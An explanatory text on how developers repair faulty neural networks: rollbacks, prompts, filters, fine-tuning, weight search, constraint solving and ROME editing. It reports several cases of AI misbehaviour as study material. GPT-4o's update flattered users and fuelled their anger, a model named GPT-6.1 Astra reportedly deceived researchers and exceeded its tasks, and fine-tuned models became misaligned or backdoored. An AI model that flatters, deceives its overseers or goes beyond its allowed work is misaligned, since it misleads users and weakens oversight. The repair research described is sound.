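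On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release an update of GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT service. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the problem was clear by Sunday, three days after the release began. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable.

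The suspected cause was in reinforcement learning, which scores each answer using several rules called reward signals. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest answer scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66, if feedback counts for a fifth of the total, but lower, 0.65 to 0.75, if it counts for half. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy. The other changes involved the use of newer data and the model's memory of earlier conversations, and each change had looked beneficial on its own.

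Tests of the finished update didn't reveal the problem either. The standard tests gave good results, but none measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the update in an A/B test also seemed to like it. This isn't surprising, since OpenAI judges such tests partly by the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that it had just used for training. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the other results and released the update. It has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block a release, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the company's written guidelines already said the model shouldn't be sycophantic.

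A developer can return to an earlier version only if it has kept one that works. Doing so also gives up whatever the update had improved, and the next update can have the same fault if the training process stays the same. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI therefore also promised to refine its core training techniques.

A developer who finds the fault before release can keep the old version in use. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The launch had been due in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model had not followed instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and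 gone beyond its assigned tasks.

Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had done well on a test of that last kind, so a good result for one version doesn't guarantee one for the next. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks and checked whether they went beyond the target they were allowed to work on. GPT-6 Astra never did, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol did in 48% of cases when it ran without the usual safeguards.

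Developers can also pause training. Before the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. OpenAI held back some larger reinforcement learning runs for longer, and restarted a large one on 28 August under stricter security and safety requirements. Pausing delays new models but is easier than repairing a model after a bad training run.

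### Prompts and filters

Changing the system prompt can be even faster than going back to an old version, as it was with GPT-4o. The model processes the extra text with every request, which takes a little more computation, and new instructions can have side effects. When Anthropic instructed Claude Code to keep its answers short, a test score fell by 3%. A new prompt is also only healing. It leaves the model itself unchanged, so the failure can return in any product that uses the model without that prompt.

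Emergency changes to a prompt can also confuse a later investigation. According to Fortune, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted GPT-4o's hidden instructions, compared them with those in use after the rollback, and found differences that could explain the flattery. But OpenAI had edited the prompt to reduce the flattery, so such differences may not reveal the original cause.

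A filter is a separate program that blocks or replaces some of a model's inputs or outputs. It can be a list of forbidden words or another network that detects a kind of failure. Zhipu's filter for stopping garbled and repetitive answers uses a rule that doesn't examine the text.

Rare failures are hard to filter out without blocking many good answers. Suppose 1 in 1,000 answers is harmful, and a filter catches 95% of the harmful ones but blocks 1% of the good ones. Out of 100,000 answers, it blocks 95 of the 100 harmful ones and 999 good ones, so about 91% of the blocked answers are good. A stricter filter lets fewer harmful answers through but blocks more good ones.

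Filters work best when a single answer is enough to detect the failure. They work poorly for sycophancy, because agreeing with a user is often correct. Filtering also leaves the model unchanged, so it will keep producing the same failures, including any that the filter doesn't detect.

### Training on the failures

Further training changes the weights without anyone having to know which of them caused the failure. The simplest way is to fine-tune the network on the inputs it got wrong, paired with the right answers. If there are few such inputs, this tends to correct the network's answers to them and not much else.

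In *Few-Shot Guided Mix for DNN Repairing*, Ren, Yu and colleagues tested this on a classifier for ten kinds of object. They degraded 10,000 test images with a mixture of changes to contrast, rotation and colour, and kept the images the network then misclassified. After they fine-tuned the network on 1,000 of these, it classified only 13.7% of the rest correctly, compared with the 10% expected from random guessing.

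A network overfits when it learns details of the examples instead of what they have in common. Suppose an engineer has twenty photographs of dogs in fog, and twelve happen to show a fence. The network can lower its loss by learning what dogs look like in fog or by learning to label anything with a fence "dog". Twenty photographs may not be enough for the first solution to reach a lower loss than the second.

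Fang, Li and colleagues point out in *PatchNAS* that if the failures are added to the original training data, the network may concentrate on the original data and neglect the failures. If 100 of 50,100 training images are failures, they make up 0.2% of the data and hardly affect the average loss. An engineer can show them to the network more often, but the network may then overfit to them.

Fine-tuning on failures alone can also destroy old abilities, because the same weights handle many inputs and the new training leaves out the old ones. For example, a network that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with weights (1, 0) correctly gives 1 for an old input, (1, 1), but gives 0 for a failing input, (0, 1), when it should also give 1. Fine-tuning on the failing input alone raises w₂ to 1 and leaves w₁ unchanged, so the old input then gives 2.

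| Training | Weights afterwards | Failing input (should be 1) | Old input (should be 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| On the failing input alone | (1, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| On both inputs | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| On the failing input alone, with a penalty for changing the weights | (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Training on only the failing input raises the second weight until that output is right, but this makes the old output wrong. Training on both inputs, known as replay, produces weights that give the right output for both. In the last row, the loss is the squared error plus the squared change in the weights. This halves the damage to the old output but also leaves half of the failure uncorrected.

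Replay is therefore better when the old data is available and the network can satisfy both sets of examples. Someone who has downloaded a finished model without its training data can record the model's good answers to a wide range of questions and replay those. But replay doesn't make the failures more varied. When Ren and colleagues added all 50,000 original training images, the share of unseen failures that the network got right rose only from 13.7% to 15.4%.

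### Making more examples like the failures

If collecting more failures is too slow, an engineer can alter existing training images to resemble them. This is a form of data augmentation. FSGMix, the method that Ren and colleagues introduced, works as follows:

1. For each failed image, find a mixture of operations, such as rotation and contrast changes, that would make the network classify it correctly.
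2. Fit a probability distribution to the mixtures found.
3. Draw two new mixtures from this distribution for each training image, and use them to make two altered copies.
4. Train the network to classify the original image correctly and to give similar answers for all three versions.

With the same 1,000 failures, the repaired network got 26.9% of unseen failures right, or 27.2% when the repair also included the original training images. It got about 22% right on images degraded by three other mixtures, so much of the gain seems to be a general tolerance of altered images rather than a repair of one particular weakness.

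DeepRepair, by Yu and colleagues, copies the appearance of the failures more directly. It uses style transfer, which gives one picture the look of another while keeping its content. A clear photograph of a dog can take on the fog of a failed photograph, and the label "dog" is still correct. The method first clusters the failures into five groups and usually picks typical members of each group as the style sources. It also mixes in ordinary changes such as rotation so that the network doesn't overfit to one kind of fog.

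Yu and colleagues tried this on 15 kinds of degradation, including snow, blur and camera noise, with 1,000 failures of each kind. One of their three networks then got an average of 55% of the unseen failures right, ranging from 35% to 69% depending on the degradation. Accuracy on clean images did not fall. The clustering contributed little, since picking the models at random gave an average of 54%. On the strongest network, a general augmentation method that doesn't imitate the failures did about as well.

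The number of failures used for repair probably matters a lot. When Fang and colleagues ran DeepRepair with 100 failures on the same network design, it corrected an average of 31% of unseen failures. Their test differed in other ways too, so using fewer failures may not explain the whole gap.

Style transfer is useful only if the failures share a visual style. It won't help a network that confuses two breeds of dog in clear photographs. For a language model, the equivalent is to have another model write many variations of a failed prompt, with good answers. In both cases someone has to decide what counts as similar to the failures, and a wrong guess produces thousands of irrelevant examples.

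### Changing less of the network

PatchNAS, a method by Fang and colleagues, avoids most damage to old abilities by leaving the original weights unchanged. It adds a detector and a small second network, called the patch. The detector estimates whether the main network is likely to fail on an input and which stage matters most for that failure. If a failure seems likely, the patch adds a correction to that stage's output. All other inputs get the same answer as before, so only false alarms can cause regressions.

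Given 100 failures, the patch corrected 37% of unseen failures on the same network design. Training it took about ten minutes for most networks, because it needed only 3% to 6% of the training images, while several of the methods that retrain everything took hours. An update for a device in the field is also smaller, at 8% to 23% of the original network's size. But this method, too, is closer to healing than to repair, because the fault remains in the original weights and the patched network depends on the detector to recognise it.

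Another option is to retrain only the last layer, which suits a classifier that relies on a misleading cue. Suppose the earlier layers supply two features, "shape" (how wolf-like the animal looks) and "snow", and the last layer computes the score for "wolf" as 1 × shape + 2 × snow. The network classifies an image as a wolf if the score is above 1, and as a dog otherwise. A dog in snow, with a shape value of 0.2 and a snow value of 1, scores 2.2 and is classified as a wolf. A wolf on grass, with a shape value of 0.9 and a snow value of 0, scores 0.9 and is classified as a dog.

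To correct this, an engineer collects equal numbers of photos of dogs and wolves in snow and on grass, then retrains the last layer on them. Snow no longer helps to predict the animal, so its weight should shrink towards zero. With a score of 2 × shape + 0 × snow, the dog gets 0.4 and the wolf 1.8, so both are classified correctly. Retraining takes little time and relatively few examples because everything before the last layer stays fixed.

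The method works only if the earlier layers already compute useful features of the animal. If they respond only to snow, no choice of weights in the last layer will help. The engineer also has to know the cue to balance the photographs, and heatmaps often fail to reveal a cue that nobody suspects.

### Undoing emergent misalignment

Further training on a narrow set of bad answers can itself cause broad failures, as in emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*) produced it in GPT-4o by training on 6,000 programming answers with security flaws, and also by training on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for ways to make money quickly.

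Their explanation is that the model learned to imitate many characters from its original training text, including malicious ones. A malicious character is more likely to give bad car advice, so fine-tuning on such advice can strengthen that character and its other habits. They found a "toxic persona" feature that was more active in all the misaligned models, and steering with it changed how misaligned the answers were.

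If this explanation is right, a little training on good answers should weaken the character again. Wang and colleagues took the model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code, four examples at a time. After 35 steps, or about 140 examples, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, a single ambiguous case. (The paper gives the number as 120 in one place and 200 in another.) After 35 steps of training on correct health advice, which was unrelated to the original fault, 0.5% of answers were misaligned.

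The reversal was only partial. In a broader set of tests, all the bad behaviours became less common, but some had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model trained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that unrelated good data mainly suppresses the general misbehaviour, while data on the original subject does more to undo what caused it.

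*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that examples that misaligned a model can also be used to realign it. In one experiment, a well-behaved "teacher" model processed 800 of these examples and gave a probability to every possible next token. The misaligned model then learned to match these probabilities, and its misalignment fell to nearly zero. This method requires a well-behaved model whose probabilities are available, and a developer may be able to use the version from before the fine-tuning.

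### Whether the reversal lasts

Later experiments cast doubt on whether a small amount of good data removes the fault. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained the language model Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model at once, and further training on risky advice no longer misaligned it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again.

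This doesn't refute the GPT-4o result, which came from a different model and different data, but it does mean that a difference in style can look like a repair. The good examples in such a test should therefore resemble the bad ones in everything but content. Rao and colleagues also got these effects when they trained only a very small set of added weights and left the original ones fixed, so restricting a change to a few weights doesn't guarantee a small change in behaviour.

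A repaired model can also pass the usual tests and still fail when a prompt resembles the bad training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026, *Conditional misalignment*) misaligned GPT-4o by fine-tuning it on insecure code, then fine-tuned it on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. After 10,000 examples, it gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when a system prompt told it to format its answers as Python code, 0.41% were misaligned, about ten times as many as without that prompt. GPT-4o without any of this fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers.

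Few bad answers remained, about one in 240, and the factor of ten is imprecise because the lower of the two rates is so close to zero. The effect was much larger when good and bad data were mixed from the start, as they probably would be in an ordinary training set with some bad examples. After training on 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation, GPT-4o looked aligned on the standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when it had to format them as code. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

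The standard questions are therefore not enough to check such a repair. The engineer also needs prompts that share the subject or format of the bad data, and these are hard to write if nobody knows which data was bad.

Models deliberately trained to be harmful may be harder to restore. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026), Llama 3.1 went through five rounds of harmful training and realignment. Realigning it with a public dataset of preferred and rejected answers lowered its score for unsafe behaviour only from 0.74 to 0.63 in the first round. Training it on the harmful dataset with the preferences reversed worked best, but even this didn't return the model to its earlier state, and its usefulness declined modestly over the rounds.

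Avoiding the misalignment may often be easier than reversing it. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that only 2 of 12 open models became consistently misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, and that models learned the intended task before the misalignment appeared. Stopping training earlier avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of the performance on the task. For models that developers can fine-tune only through a company's API, without access to intermediate versions, a lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment. Developers who fine-tune a model themselves can save it at regular intervals, test each saved version, and go back to the last one that behaves well.

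## Repairing selected weights by search or by constraint solving

Fine-tuning usually changes every weight a little, including many that had nothing to do with the failure. Software engineers have developed methods that change only selected weights, much as a programmer corrects one line of a program. Some of these methods try many new values and keep the best ones. Others turn the required answers into constraints and calculate the smallest change that satisfies them. Most tests of both kinds of method have used image classifiers that are tiny by today's standards.

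### Searching for new values

Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019), in *Arachne*, introduced a search method of the same name. It needs some inputs that the network gets wrong and some that it gets right, and works as follows:

1. Give every weight two scores. The first is the size of the loss gradient, which shows how strongly the weight affects the error. The second, forward impact, is the weight's share of the next unit's total, multiplied by that unit's effect on the output. If a weight supplies 3 of a total of 4 and the unit's effect is 2, its forward impact is 1.5.
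2. Calculate both scores on the failing inputs and on an equal number of correct ones. Divide each failing score by one plus the corresponding correct score, which favours weights that matter mainly for the failures.
3. Keep a weight unless another weight beats it on both scores. In the main tests, this left 8 to 14 weights on average.
4. Create 100 candidate repairs, each a list of random new values for these weights, within the range typical of their layer.
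5. Improve the candidates by differential evolution. For each candidate, the program picks three others and adds part of the difference between two of them to the third. If the three values for some weight are 0.4, 0.9 and 0.5, the new value might be 0.4 + 0.75 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.7. The new candidate replaces the old one if it does at least as well.
6. Stop after 100 rounds, or earlier if the best candidate hasn't changed for ten rounds.

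To compare candidates, Arachne runs the network with the new values and adds up points:

fitness = points on correct inputs + α × points on failing inputs

An input scores 1 if the answer is now right and 1/(1 + loss) if it is wrong, so a candidate gets some credit for bringing a wrong answer closer to the right one. The number α sets the balance between corrections and regressions. At its default of 10, one correction counts as much as ten new mistakes of the same size.

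Sohn and colleagues first checked the scores by damaging one weight at random. On a small classifier of clothing images, the damaged weight ranked above 99.45% of the others on average. But the network has 79,400 weights, so around 400 would still rank higher, far more than the eight or so that Arachne changes.

The search worked best when it targeted one kind of mistake at a time. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the most common mistake was calling a cat a dog. Arachne corrected 83% of the examples it worked with and 71% of the same mistakes on unseen photographs. But the repair mostly made the network more likely to answer "cat", so its accuracy on all cats rose by 40 percentage points while its accuracy on dogs fell by 37. With α set to 1, these changes were only 5.7 and 3.8 points.

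Scattered failures were harder to repair. When Sohn and colleagues gave Arachne a random tenth of all the CIFAR-10 mistakes, it corrected 10.8% of them and broke 3.1% of the correct answers. (The latter figure is 0.3% in the paper's text, but the 3.1% in its table fits the counts.) Overall, the network got about 14 fewer answers right out of 10,000.

### Choosing what to change

Other search methods differ mainly in how they choose which parts of the network to change. CARE picks units by their causal effect, meaning how much the unwanted behaviour changes when it sets a unit's activation to different values. Like activation patching, this can rule out a unit that is active during failures but doesn't influence them. CARE then searches for new weights with a swarm of candidates that move towards the best values found so far. You and colleagues also describe NeuRecover, which uses versions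 of the network saved during training. It looks for a saved version that gave the right answer to an input the finished network gets wrong, and compares the two versions to find weights it can safely change.

*Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) chooses which units to repair by their Shapley values, a way of dividing a joint result fairly among the contributors. Suppose an output is 0 without units A and B, 2 with A alone, 4 with B alone and 10 with both. A adds 2 if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 4. By the same calculation, B's is 6. Computing exact values for a whole network would require trying every combination of units, so the method approximates them with one backward pass.

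Sun and colleagues tested the method on backdoors, among other faults. A backdoor is a hidden rule, planted by an attacker, that makes a network give a chosen answer whenever an image contains a certain pattern. The method compares the units' Shapley values in the faulty network and a clean one, first for whole layers and then within the most suspicious layers. It then searches for new weights with an algorithm that learns which weights need to change together. On one network, this reduced the backdoors' success rate by 98.7% and accuracy by about 1%. On a larger network, the method took three minutes, while CARE took almost 11 hours.

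The comparison with a clean network is a serious limitation in practice, because anyone with a clean copy from before the attack could use that copy instead. It would be more useful to know how well the method finds a backdoor in a downloaded model that has no clean version.

It is also unclear how much of a network to change. *ArchRepair* (2023) compares further training of one unit, one layer, one block of layers and the whole network. Training the whole network usually gave the highest accuracy but always took longest. Training a block gave the best results of the other three, and on the smallest network it took about half as long as training the whole network. The ArchRepair method therefore picks one suspicious block and searches for both a better design and better weights for it. Faults in several distant blocks would presumably be harder to repair this way.

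### Calculating the smallest change

A search can end without correcting a single failure, and it can't show that no repair exists. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, developed PRDNN, a method that gives definite answers to both questions for a list of inputs. A network with one input x and two units shows how it works:

score = ReLU(w₁x − 1) − 2 × ReLU(w₂x − 1)

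ReLU turns negative totals into zero. Let w₁ be 2 and w₂ be 1, and let the network label the input "dog" if the score is positive and "wolf" if it is negative. For x = 2, the units output 3 and 1, so the score is 3 − 2 × 1 = 1 and the label is "dog". Suppose the correct label is "wolf", and we want a score of at most −1 to leave some margin.

Both units are on for this input, so ReLU leaves their totals unchanged. If we change the weights by d₁ and d₂, the score becomes 1 + 2d₁ − 4d₂. The repair problem is then:

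- make |d₁| + |d₂| as small as possible,
- while 1 + 2d₁ − 4d₂ ≤ −1.

Changing only the first weight would require d₁ = −1. Changing only the second requires d₂ = 0.5, and no combination of changes to both is smaller. The repaired network has w₂ = 1.5 and a score of 3 − 2 × 2 = −1. This is a linear program because the constraints are linear, and so is the quantity to minimise once each absolute value is split into a positive and a negative part. Standard software solves such problems efficiently. A real repair has one variable for every weight in the chosen layer and at least one constraint for every listed input.

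The formula for the score holds only while both units stay on. If w₂ fell below 0.5, the second unit would switch off for x = 2, and lowering the weight further would have no effect. Twenty units can be on or off in more than a million combinations, and a solver may have to check many of them. Sotoudeh and Thakur report that an earlier method of this kind repaired only three inputs of a small aircraft network after running for days.

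PRDNN avoids this by keeping two copies of the network. The first copy never changes and only determines which units are on. The second calculates the answer with the repaired weights, using the on/off pattern from the first. Changing the weights of one layer in the second copy can't switch any unit on or off, so the score is always a linear function of those weights.

The set of inputs that share an on/off pattern is called a linear region, because the network's output is a linear function of the input there. In the example, the first unit switches on at x = 0.5 and the second at x = 1. With two copies, the repair doesn't move these borders, so it has no effect below 1, where the second unit is off. Above 1, the repair changes the score from 1 to 1 − x, so *every* input in that region changes from "dog" to "wolf". This corrects any wolves among them, but any dogs are now misclassified and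 count as regressions.

For one layer of this two-copy network, PRDNN is guaranteed either to find the smallest change that gives the right answer for every listed input or to prove that no such change exists. The size of the change is measured in the weights, and a small change in the weights can alter many answers. An engineer can protect answers that are already correct by adding their inputs to the list, but a longer list is harder to satisfy, and the repair may still change the answers for inputs left out.

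Sotoudeh and Thakur tried this on SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 weights, and 752 photographs that often fool such networks. The method found a repair for seven of ten layers, proved that none existed for two, and ran out of time on one. Repairing the best layer lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 5.3 percentage points, compared with 13.4 or more for fine-tuning until the network classified all 752 photographs correctly. They had no set of similar photographs to test the repair on, so it may have fixed few errors beyond those 752.

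### Repairing whole regions

PRDNN can also repair all the points on a line or a flat area in the space of possible inputs. For example, a line might run from a clear image of a digit to the same image in thick fog. It would include every density of fog in between, which a list of photographs can't. The network's linear regions divide the line into segments. The output changes linearly along each segment, so if both ends satisfy the constraints, every point between them does too. The solver therefore only has to handle a finite list of end points.

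For 100 such lines, the list had 16,024 points. The repaired digit classifier was right at every point on all 100 lines. When Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired the second of its three layers, accuracy on other foggy digits rose from 19.5% to about 62%, while accuracy on clear ones fell by 2.4 points. Fine-tuning with good settings reached almost 80% on foggy digits and lost 3.2 points on clear ones. It took less than two seconds, compared with 11 minutes for the repair. With bad settings, fine-tuning lost 31 points on clear digits. So the guarantee for the listed lines didn't bring better results on similar images, but PRDNN avoided the risk of choosing bad training settings.

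In *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, Fu and Li (2021) object that PRDNN can make the output jump at the border between two regions. In the example above, the score drops from 1 to 0 at x = 1. Changing one layer can also affect inputs unrelated to the failure. Their method, REASSURE, keeps the original weights unchanged and adds a small patch network for the region that contains the failing input.

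In the paper's example, a network has two inputs between 0 and 1, and its output must stay between 0 and 2. In one region it computes 3x₁ + x₂ − 1, which gives 2.6 for the input (0.9, 0.9). Linear programming gives −½x₁ − ½x₂ as the smallest correction that keeps the output within the limits across the whole region. Adding it lowers the output for (0.9, 0.9) to 1.7. A second part of the patch, the support network, outputs 1 inside the region and falls quickly to 0 outside it, so the correction applies in full inside the region and fades out just beyond the border without a jump.

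An engineer may also want to keep the network's original design, perhaps because the device that runs it can't handle a second copy or a patch. Architecture-preserving repair, or APRNN, uses linear programming to change only the existing weights. In the two-weight example, extra constraints could keep both units on for x = 2, and w₂ = 1.5 would then also work in the ordinary network. But the second unit would switch on at x = 2/3 instead of 1, so inputs between those values would get new scores as well. In tests by Sun and colleagues, APRNN's repairs against deliberately altered images reduced accuracy by up to 34%.

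| Method | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Search, as in Arachne or CARE | Nothing | Whether even the listed failures are corrected |
| PRDNN with listed inputs | Right answers for all of them, if the chosen layer allows it | Similar inputs and all unlisted correct answers |
| PRDNN with lines or flat areas | Right answers at every point in them, if the chosen layer allows it | Everything outside them |
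| REASSURE | The required output throughout the failing input's region, and no change in regions that don't border it | Similar inputs in other regions |

REASSURE's guarantee is the strongest of these, but a region can be very small. Two photographs fall in the same region only if they switch exactly the same units on and off, which is unlikely in a network with many thousands of units. A patch for one photograph of a dog in fog would therefore probably not help with another. The guarantee also assumes that a single requirement is right for the whole region.

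### Why larger networks are harder

One obstacle is the number of regions, which Sotoudeh and Thakur expect to grow roughly as the number of units raised to the number of dimensions that the repair covers. With 1,000 units, that is about a thousand regions along a line, a million in a plane and 10¹⁵ in five dimensions. Their aircraft network, which advises pilots how to avoid a collision, has five inputs, so they repaired ten two-dimensional slices of its input space instead. They could do this only by changing the last layer. The repair also corrected 5,176 of 5,466 other known violations of a safety rule and broke none of 5,466 correct answers, so the gain went well beyond the guarantee.

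Some repair methods are also limited to certain network designs. REASSURE requires activation functions made of straight pieces, such as ReLU, and so does PRDNN when it repairs lines and areas. Many newer networks use smooth activation functions, so they have no linear regions. PRDNN can still repair listed inputs in these networks, but repairing a wide layer requires solving a very large linear program. Search methods avoid these restrictions, though a study by You and colleagues found that repair methods in general became less effective as models grew.

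Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues (2026) adapted Arachne's kind of search in *REPTRAN* to repair a vision transformer, an image classifier with the same basic design as language models. Their method changes 472 weights in the last block, giving priority to weights attached to units that are strongly active during the failures and whose activations vary differently for right and wrong answers. On average, it corrected 74.7% of unseen failures of the targeted kind, compared with 17.1% for Arachne and 8.3% for a search over 472 randomly chosen weights.

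The method also broke 1.5% of correct answers on average, compared with 0.2% for Arachne. Ishimoto and colleagues call this trade-off reasonable, but the counts are less encouraging. The most successful repair corrected 20 of 21 failures but broke about 80 correct answers, and the worst corrected about 12 of 13 but broke nearly 500. These figures don't include any untargeted mistakes that the repairs may also have corrected.

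The fitness formula probably contributes to this because it averages the points within each group before multiplying the failing group's average by 10. With 19 failures and around 9,000 correct answers, one correction counts as much as several thousand new mistakes of the same size. A lower α would presumably protect more correct answers but fix fewer failures.

Constraint methods for transformers have mostly been limited to the last layer, where the scores are a linear function of the weights. PRoViT, for instance, repairs only the last layer of a vision transformer, by linear programming, fine-tuning or both. But a last layer with two output classes has few weights, which makes it hard to satisfy a long list of constraints. With 768 inputs, it has 1,536 weights, while an earlier layer with 768 units could have almost 590,000.

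*WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore repairs the second-to-last layer in text classifiers. The scores are not a linear function of these weights, so the method uses a linear approximation that is accurate for small changes. It solves for a small change that corrects the failures and preserves a list of good answers, recalculates the approximation at the new weights, and repeats until the real network meets the constraints. In tests on texts reworded to fool the classifiers, it corrected every listed failure and preserved every listed good answer. It also did up to 18.8 percentage points better on unseen attacks than methods based on fine-tuning.

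If the layer to be repaired has too little influence on the scores, Hsu and colleagues first fine-tune it together with the last layer. They choose the test examples according to the answers after this step, so their count of regressions misses any answers that the fine-tuning broke. WARP also guarantees that small changes to the numbers entering the repaired layer won't flip a corrected answer, but this doesn't show which rewordings of a text are safe.

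These classifiers choose between a few labels, but a chatbot may have 100,000 possible tokens at every step. Making one token score highest therefore takes almost 100,000 constraints per step. An engineer would also have to specify which answers are acceptable, and most questions have too many good answers to list.

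## Editing and steering language models

An engineer who can't list every acceptable answer can instead choose one fact or habit to change. Model editing rewrites a fact by making a small, computed change to the weights. Researchers use steering to test whether a feature causes a behaviour, but it can also strengthen or weaken a habit in ordinary use. Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge that a model shouldn't have.

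### How ROME writes a fact into the weights

Much of the work on editing goes back to ROME, which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, recalls facts such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. Using causal tracing, a form of activation patching, they added random noise to the numbers that represent the words "Space Needle", then restored the original activations in one place at a time.

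Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one middle layer at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. Most of this effect came from the layer's MLP, the part that processes each token separately.

An MLP ends by multiplying a list of numbers by a matrix of weights, W. Meng and colleagues treat this step as a lookup. The list that enters is the key, k, which represents the subject. The list that comes out, Wk, is the value, which represents what the model recalls about the subject. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME does the following:

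1. Run the model on 50 short random texts that end in "Space Needle", and average the keys at the last token. This gives k.
2. Keep the weights fixed and search for a value, v, that makes the model answer "Paris". A penalty discourages values that change how the model continues "Space Needle is a".
3. Change W so that it returns v for k and disturbs other keys as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution:

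new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

- v − Wk is the gap between the new value and the old one.
- C is KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys from a sample of Wikipedia text. It measures how heavily other keys use each direction. Multiplying by its inverse, C⁻¹, steers the change away from busy directions.
- (C⁻¹k)ᵀk is a single number. Dividing by it makes the edit exact, because the new W times k is Wk + (v − Wk) = v.
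- Λ is the gap after this division. The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row, so that Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ is a matrix of the same size as W.

For example, suppose W has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it returns every key unchanged. If the sample contains the key (1, 0) four times and (0, 1) once, C has the rows (4, 0) and (0, 1). If k is (1, 1) and v is (1, 3.5), the gap v − Wk is (0, 2.5), C⁻¹k is (0.25, 1), and (C⁻¹k)ᵀk is 1.25, so Λ is (0, 2). The formula adds a matrix with the rows (0, 0) and (0.5, 2), and the new W has the rows (1, 0) and (0.5, 3).

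| Key | Value before | Value after the edit | The same edit without C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the edited fact | (1, 1) | (1, 3.5) | (1, 3.5) |
| (1, 0), common | (1, 0) | (1, 0.5) | (1, 1.25) |
| (0, 1), rare | (0, 1) | (0, 3) | (0, 2.25) |

Both edits give the right value for the chosen key. Using C changes the common key's value less and the rare key's value more, and lowers the total squared change over the five sampled keys from 7.8 to 5. The remaining change means that even a perfect edit disturbs other knowledge.

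Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their collection of 21,919 false statements for insertion into a model. After an edit, GPT-2 XL preferred the false answer to the true one in nearly 100% of tests with the original wording and 96.4% with other wordings. For similar subjects, which the edit should not affect, it preferred the true answer in 75.4% of tests, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered that figure to 40.4%. When they changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, ROME left the physicist Robert Millikan's field unchanged, but two other editing methods also caused the model to describe Millikan as a medical scientist.

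ROME changes a fact in one direction only. An engineer who edits "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" has to edit "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" separately. The method also needs a subject and a new answer, so it is much better suited to correcting a wrong birthplace than to stopping a habit such as repeating sentences.

### Whether locating a fact shows where to edit it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the best place to change a fact is the place that holds it. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, already recalled correctly. For each fact, they compared how much of the right answer a layer could restore in causal tracing with how well ROME worked when it edited that layer.

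The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, which ROME edits by default in this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. ROME almost always succeeded except in the last layer, so there was little variation to explain, but the result also held for other measures of success, such as answers to reworded questions. When Hase and colleagues tried erasing facts, strengthening them and using other editing methods, tracing never explained more than another 3.2% of the variation.

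They suggest that the layers build up an answer step by step, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. Causal tracing shows where information passes through the network, but a repair can work somewhere else. Tracing did draw attention to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works better than at other tokens. Meng and colleagues also found that, on average across many facts, edits to the middle layers highlighted by tracing carried over best to other wordings. Average tracing results are therefore a reasonable basis for choosing a default layer, but the trace of a single fact is a poor guide to where to edit it.

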